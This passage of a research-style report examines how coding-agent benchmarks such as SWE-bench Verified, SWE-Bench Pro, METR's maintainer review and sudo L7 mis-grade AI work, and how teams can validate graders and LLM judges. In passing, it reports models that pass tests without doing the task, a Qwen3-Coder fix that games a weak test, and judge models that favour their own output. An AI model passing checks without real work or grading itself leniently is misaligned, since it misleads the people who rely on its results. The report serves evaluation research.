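Three of these faults mainly produce false failures, but the audit's numbers show that broken tasks don't only lower scores. With a pass rate of 80.3%, the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agent-assisted count, only 531 tasks were sound, so even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 7.7% of the set. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 broken tasks, or 14.4%. These minimums are too low if some of the tasks that the filter didn't flag are also broken.

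Some of those passes may be deserved. A model can write a correct solution that happens to use the name a strict test expects. It can also reproduce the original fix from memory, or pass a low-coverage test with an incomplete solution. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

The audit depended on people judging whether a developer could reasonably infer a missing requirement, a rating task with the problems of severity and wording described earlier. Engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Their judgments matched the review's fault categories in 74% of cases, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. The filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts. A false pass leaves no failure to investigate, so the audit probably missed more false passes than false failures.

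OpenAI also has some stake in the result, since it competes on the benchmark with its own models. But independent work also finds many faulty tasks.

### Estimates from loosened and strengthened tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for overly strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models answered no, which happened for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

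On tasks whose status was already known, the method flagged 89% of those that people had found too strict and 4% of those that seemed fine. The equation for grader errors also works for an auditor like this, with "too strict" in place of "pass". On SWE-Bench Pro, the method flagged only 78% of the tasks known to be too strict, so if its false-alarm rate there is also 4%, the true share of strict tasks is nearer 42% than 35%. This estimate is rough because the tasks with a known status were clear cases, and all those that seemed fine came from SWE-bench Verified.

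Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, and reran 2,186 code changes from 30 leading public leaderboard submissions that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more changes pass, they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the changes that had failed those tests, 29% now passed, and a closer look at some of them suggested that many were wrong. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected changes that were correct. If every change in that 61% were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

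Other researchers have strengthened the tests instead. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, which added tests that rejected about 20% of the code changes SWE-bench Verified had accepted from 30 leading submissions. These rejections changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

This 20% is a share of passes, while the false-pass rate p is the share of wrong attempts that pass. Suppose a model passes 75 of 100 tasks and 15 of those passes are false. If all 25 failures are deserved, the model made 40 wrong attempts and the grader accepted 15 of them, so p is 38%. The new tests can also be too strict, so some of the 20% may be correct attempts that they wrongly failed.

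These corrections move scores in opposite directions by similar amounts, so it is hard to say whether a given SWE-bench Verified score is too high or too low.

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, changing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers had judged only 249 broken, but the two counts measure different things, because 228 of the repaired tasks mainly needed changes to the grading setup or information about it. Another 141 had tests that depended on something the instructions didn't mention. The team usually added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the tests alone, and it dropped 89 tasks that it couldn't repair this way.

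The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the original version had failed the same 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Some of the improvement may come from newer models, and a fuller description also makes a task easier. Still, the improvement is good evidence that many of the original failures came from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

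### A procedure for validating a grader

Most of these faults were discovered after companies had used the scores for months or years. A team can find many of them earlier by testing the grader on attempts that the team already knows should pass or fail.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete example. In each of its 110 tasks, an AI agent adds a missing feature to a video game. Hidden tests then check the feature, often by running the whole game with several connected players. Each of eleven combinations of model and software attempted every task once, giving 1,210 submissions.

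| Check | Expected result | What a different result would indicate | Result in GameEngineBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the reference solution | Pass | A false failure or a broken setup | 220 of 220 runs passed |
| Grade the starting code, with nothing added | Fail | A false pass | Had to fail before the team accepted a task |
| Grade copies of the reference solution with planted errors | Fail | A false pass | 550 of 567 failed |
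| Grade the same submissions again | Same verdict | Unstable grading | All 1,210 verdicts stayed the same |
| Have experts review a sample of verdicts | Agreement | Either kind of error | Experts upheld all 195 |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates whether a grader ran properly from whether its verdicts distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Regrading tests only whether the grader ran properly. A grader that passed everything would also give 1,210 identical verdicts on regrading, but it would fail the checks with the starting code and the planted errors.

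The starting code has to fail the tests because the feature is missing. If it fails because the test setup lacks a file, the result is not evidence that the tests detect a missing feature.

Planted errors show which mistakes the tests can detect. For the median function, a team could write one version that doesn't sort the list, one that mishandles lists of even length, and one that returns the average. La and colleagues planted errors such as doing a step at the wrong time or failing to send the server's data to other players. Their 97% detection rate is optimistic because they had used the same errors to find and fix weak tests. It also covers only 72 of the 110 tasks, and an agent's mistakes may be subtler than planted ones. A fairer estimate would come from new errors that someone else writes after the tests are final.

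The team also measured the effect of removing the tests that run the whole game. The overall pass rate would have risen from 23.5% to 40.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have moved from fourth place to second, though this change of rank means little because the top four were statistically tied. The weaker tests would also have misjudged some models more often than others. If we treat the full set of tests as correct, the weaker set would have accepted 32% of Claude Fable 5's wrong submissions and 14% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's. A likely reason is that stronger models' failures are more often nearly right, so only a thorough test catches them.

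### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

A reference solution is the easiest correct attempt to obtain, but it is also the one the tests are most likely to accept, because developers usually wrote the two together. For example, it will pass a test that requires its exact function names, even though that test would fail a correct solution that used different names.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found wrong failures caused by the grading setup rather than the tests. Some teams disconnect the grader from the internet and preinstall the software packages that the reference solution uses. On 11 tasks graded this way, every reference solution passed, but 6 of 15 other solutions that had previously passed now failed because they used different packages or versions. All six passed again once their own packages were available. The researchers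 chose tasks where this problem was likely, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

So the team also needs correct solutions from people or models that haven't seen the reference. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task from its revised instructions alone, and kept the revision only if that solution passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents? (2026)* describes an automated version of this check for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. When an AI reviewer suspected that a test was too strict, an agent had to write a solution that followed the instructions and failed the test. The audit reported tests that reject valid solutions in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. Reviewers from two model families agreed on 963 of these, and only one family upheld the other 128. Running the solution shows that the test rejects it, but deciding whether the solution follows the instructions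 still takes judgment.

### Rerunning old evaluations

The same submission can receive a different verdict months later because the test list, the software or a website has changed. Ding and colleagues measured this by rerunning 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. They ran each one six times, three of them on a much slower computer setup.

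The new verdict consistently differed from the archived one in 23 cases, or 1.2%. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that needed a web page, which the researchers' isolated computers couldn't reach. The other seven had no clear explanation, and the differences disappeared when the team used a second computer. Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave different verdicts across the three runs on the normal setup.

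None of this changed which version of the agent came first or how three variants of the system ranked. But the winning version led by 13 tasks, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to close the gap. The same 1.2% could change which of two models ranks higher when they are one task apart.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. A team that does this should drop the same tasks for every model and publish the list, since leaving out 16 tasks can change a score by up to about 3 percentage points.

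Graders can fail for reasons other than software bugs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) provides a checklist for agent benchmarks. Ding and colleagues report that, when checked against it, seven of ten benchmarks violated outcome validity, meaning that a pass may not show success at the task. In one of them, OSWorld, changes to websites had broken some of the checks. A team can therefore rerun its reference solutions on a schedule and treat any new failure as a fault in the grader until it finds another cause.

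### Estimating error rates from a sample

Testing an automated scorer on attempts whose correct result is already known reveals faults, but it doesn't show how often those faults affect a particular model's results. To estimate that, someone has to review a random sample of the model's real passes and failures, ideally without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Passes need as much attention as failures, because models sometimes pass without doing the task.

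This kind of sample gives the share of passes that are false, not the false-pass rate p. A team can still calculate the true success rate directly:

true success rate = pass rate × share of passes that are right + failure rate × share of failures that should have passed

The earlier model has a true success rate of 80% and an observed pass rate of 75%. Reviewers would find that about 96% of its passes were right and that 32% of its failures should have passed, which gives 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80. If they check 50 passes and 50 failures, the margin of error from the review is about 5 points. That is enough to detect a seriously faulty grader, but not to determine which of two models is better when they are 2 points apart.

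Faults in tests also tend to affect every attempt at a task, so the number of tasks in the sample matters as well as the number of verdicts. Experts reviewed 195 GameEngineBench verdicts and found no errors, but the verdicts came from only 39 tasks. If the verdicts were independent, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. If errors affect whole tasks, the result is compatible with up to 7% of tasks being faulty. Expert reviews can also be wrong. Two experts reviewed 30 of the submissions separately and at first disagreed on three, partly because the task descriptions were ambiguous.

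The results of these checks should appear next to the score. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Dan and colleagues add that benchmarks need version numbers and that maintainers should release every verdict. With those verdicts, a reader can recalculate old scores after someone finds a faulty task.

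## Comparing test results with expert judgement

Even if a team's tests contain no mistakes, they may not show whether anyone would want to use the code. Suppose a chatbot adds a median function to a project, and the function correctly passes the tests because it returns the right value for every list. The project may already have a median function, leaving its developers with two to maintain. The chatbot may also have edited unrelated files or written code that nobody else can follow.

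*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from its benchmark in which a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the model had come across the code for it. An experienced engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

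### METR's review of AI-written code

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, measured how often changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would also satisfy a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes it accepts. It recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

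The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests. The other 31 are probably the failed changes that METR included as a check.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project). METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favored the models. It also told them the changes had passed automated tests, which may have made them less suspicious of bugs. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks.

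METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. When they rejected a change, they chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change doesn't fix the problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the change fixes the problem but damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

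Part of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements therefore comes from rejections for code quality, which the tests were never meant to measure. The rest comes from false passes, where maintainers rejected the code for one of the other two reasons. Better tests could in principle catch these, unless the maintainer was mistaken.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of them passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

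### Correcting for reviewers who reject good work

Some of the rejections may say more about the maintainers than the code. To estimate how many, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

corrected score = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ share of merged human changes accepted

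If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. METR published the gaps in the third row of this table, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Average over the five models | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Attempts that maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
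| Share of passes that maintainers would reject | 61% | 42% |

The correction applies the earlier formula for grader errors, with a false-failure rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI work as often as they reject good human work, and that they never accept bad work. If they sometimes overlook a bug, the corrected scores are too high.

The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

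The 32% may not all be noise. Some projects may have raised their standards since they merged the changes. The human authors had also usually been able to revise their work after reviewers commented, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore warns against treating the baseline as a fair comparison between people and AI.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and the human changes averaged about 90%. When METR counted every change above 80% as a success, the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. This suggests that fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

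METR's main analysis assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly failed a change on only one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the tasks at random. The later audits of SWE-bench Verified found many overly strict tests, so this check is weak evidence that false failures are rare.

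### Four maintainers are still four raters

Expert review brings back the rater effects that automated tests remove. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether the models wrote worse code for pytest, its tests were weaker or its maintainer was stricter.

METR calculated its margins of error as if each change were independent. This is reasonable for a claim about these maintainers, but a claim about open-source projects in general rests on only three projects. If we treat those three as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −4 to 61 points. The gap is in the same direction in all three projects, which is still useful evidence, but it doesn't justify applying the 24.2 figure to other projects.

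METR guarded against two other rater effects. It spread different models' attempts at the same task over several rounds of review, and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw a task again. It also hid who wrote each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests why this matters. It surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, human and AI changes that had passed the automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. Even with the author hidden, METR's maintainers could have recognized an AI's style or remembered a human change.

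### What the study implies about newer models

All five models are now old, and METR ran them with one agent setup. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would merge, since better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems.

METR also estimated that corrected acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The data therefore can't show whether the gap was growing.

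The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that acceptance hadn't risen for over a year. It fitted several trends to all the models but one and predicted the one left out. A flat line had an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for METR's rising line. These correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points, and with only five models, so small a difference can't distinguish no progress from slow progress.

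Entropic Thoughts also noted that nobody had measured newer models' merge rates as carefully. Later benchmarks don't repeat METR's study, but some also grade more than the tests. On one of these, sudo L7, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of attempts, up from 32.2% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, so models have improved since 2025 at more than passing tests.

### Combining tests with a rubric

METR's maintainers judged each change as a whole. A benchmark can instead have experts write down their standards in advance and then apply them to every attempt. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one.

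Programs check many of these criteria, including some that seem to need judgment. The grader checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original, broken code, where they must fail. It can also limit which files may change, and by how much, to check that the agent hasn't changed unrelated code. A language model scores qualities such as readability.

One task asks for a function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a project. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical for now, but would change if someone later changed where the new function sends its text. The maintainer had made this a blocker. Writing the standard down makes it consistent, but another maintainer might have accepted the code.

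sudo L7 gives tests a different role. Senior software engineers wrote its 60 tasks, mostly for private codebases, and a list of criteria for each. The benchmark grades an attempt in four steps:

1. A program records the agent's changes and everything it did and wrote.
2. For 44 of the tasks, the program runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests.
3. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the record and the test output. It can also run the code. It gives a verdict of pass, partial or fail on each criterion.
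4. A fixed rule combines the verdicts. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the two most serious categories.

These two categories contain 374 of the 1,287 criteria, and 54% of the 374 aren't about whether the code works. In one task, a user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file. Deploying the corrected file could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, so the agent has to warn the user.

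In FrontierCode, failing a blocking test fails the whole attempt, even if the test is faulty. In sudo L7, the rater treats test output only as evidence and can disregard a test that rejects a valid solution. The drawback is that every verdict depends on a rater, even about whether the code works.

The strict passing rule also makes the grader's mistakes more serious. A task has about six decisive criteria on average. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt met, and its mistakes were independent, a faultless attempt at a task with six decisive criteria would fail 26% of the time.

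Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate graders with a software engineer on 293 verdicts. Each grader agreed with the engineer 85–86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because the verdicts came from only five tasks and GPT-6 Sol wasn't one of the three graders. In addition, when all three graders agreed, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which probably increased agreement.

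The engineers built every task around something a leading model had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work.

### Rater effects in LLM judges

Language models, like human raters, can be severe or lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. A correlation shows whether a judge ranks essays as people do, so it doesn't change if the judge takes 200 points off every essay.

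Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one judge, Amazon's Nova Lite model, failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but it then passed 16% that should have failed. Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that correcting for severity changed which judges agreed best with people.

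A judge's severity can also change when its developer updates it. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge lowered the average score by 133 points. A team that switched judges between two evaluations could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the work.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and had each one assess 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. In the main analysis, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores. Stable differences between participants, meaning that some people tended to score higher than others whichever rater assessed them, explained only 10.5%.

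The table uses two models to illustrate what this means for patients. Results are per 100 people, 30 of whom had reported enough symptoms to need further assessment.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a person who needs assessment above one who doesn't | 81% | 80% |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| People who needed assessment but weren't flagged | 14 | 1 |
| People flagged unnecessarily | 8 | 51 |

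Seemingly trivial choices also affected the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

The 30.0% figure depends on which models Lin included, and some were small and inaccurate. But the problem remains with more careful choices. Among 44 raters with sensible settings, two chosen at random still disagreed on 31% of participants. For raters that ranked people reasonably well, resetting the thresholds with 40 labeled interviews raised accuracy from about 60% to 75% and halved disagreement, but they still disagreed on one person in five.

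Question order also affects some judges. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of ten questions about hateful comments, only the four least capable of nine models became significantly less likely to give the more hateful ratings.

A judge's severity may leave the order of the AI systems unchanged, but self-preference favors one of them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether code would pass particular unit tests, then compared their answers with the real results. They calculated this ratio for each judge:

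self-preference = (how often it wrongly passes its own failures) ÷ (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, even though the questions had right answers. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though it got 97% of its verdicts right. It so rarely passed other models' failures that passing even a modest number of its own produced a large ratio.

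A strong model's bugs may also be harder for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping attempts by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. Favoritism remains one possible explanation. Another is that a model that misunderstood a task when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again as a judge. Either would be a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

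They also studied HealthBench, a medical chat test with more subjective criteria. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The Llama models showed no such preference. In a separate test of whether models follow instructions, using a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

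### A procedure for mixed evaluation

A bug in Django, a framework for building websites, shows how tests and expert review can work together. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it to the screen, and a "flush" sends it immediately. In one part of Django, calling `flush` had no effect, and the task was to fix this.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined fixes from two small models. Devstral made `flush` work, while Qwen3-Coder left it broken and made the program flush every time it wrote anything. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes more text and then checks whether any flush has happened, so both fixes pass. The last two columns show the results of two further tests that Gao ran.

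| Version | Official test | `flush` works when called | Works with outputs that can't flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Django's own fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen3-Coder's fix | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Devstral's fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A team could evaluate fixes like these as follows.

1. **Test what can be tested.** For this task, a program can check that calling `flush` works and that other features still do. Whether the fix is readable and suits the rest of Django takes judgment. The team validates the tests, runs them on every attempt and saves the verdicts before anyone reviews the code.

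2. **Sample both passes and failures at random.** Qwen3-Coder's fix would be among the passes, so a team that reviewed only failures would never see it. The sample should cover many tasks, not just many attempts.

3. **Add known good and known bad work.** Here the good work could be Django's own fix and a correct one by an engineer who hasn't seen it. The bad work could be a fix with a planted error. The first shows how often reviewers reject sound code, as in METR's study, and the second shows how often they miss a fault.

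4. **Hide the author and the test result.** Reviewers should be able to run the code, but a message that it has passed may discourage them from looking for bugs. At least two people should review some of the same changes in each project, so that the team can separate a strict reviewer from a project where the models do badly.

5. **Ask for a decision and a reason.** A careful reviewer would reject Qwen3-Coder's fix because calling `flush` still does nothing. That is a false pass, so the team should add Gao's two tests and rescore every model. If a reviewer rejected Devstral's fix because of its style, the test verdict would remain a pass.

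6. **Use an LLM judge only after checking it.** If experts can't review enough attempts, a judge can extend their work. The team should compare its verdicts with theirs separately for each model, choose a judge from a different developer and keep the same version throughout. It also needs to recheck the judge on a fixed set of examples. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of five version changes.

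7. **Report the two results separately.** In this invented example, two models each attempt 200 tasks like the Django one. The reviewers see 60 passes and 30 failures from each model, along with 60 human changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 150 of 200 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Passes that reviewers accepted | 26 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Failures that reviewers accepted | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
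| Estimated share of all attempts that reviewers would accept | 35% | 52% |
| Human changes that reviewers accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Acceptance relative to human changes | 47% | 69% |

The fourth row weights the samples by the number of passes and failures. For model A, this gives 0.75 × 26/60 + 0.25 × 3/30, or 35%. The margin of error is about 10 points for model A and about 7 for model B, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

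Model A passes the tests more often, but the reviewers would accept model B's code more often. Averaging each model's two results would give 55% for A and 56% for B and hide this difference. A team that needs a script to run once might reasonably choose A, if the tests cover what the script has to do. A team that will maintain the code for years should probably choose B.
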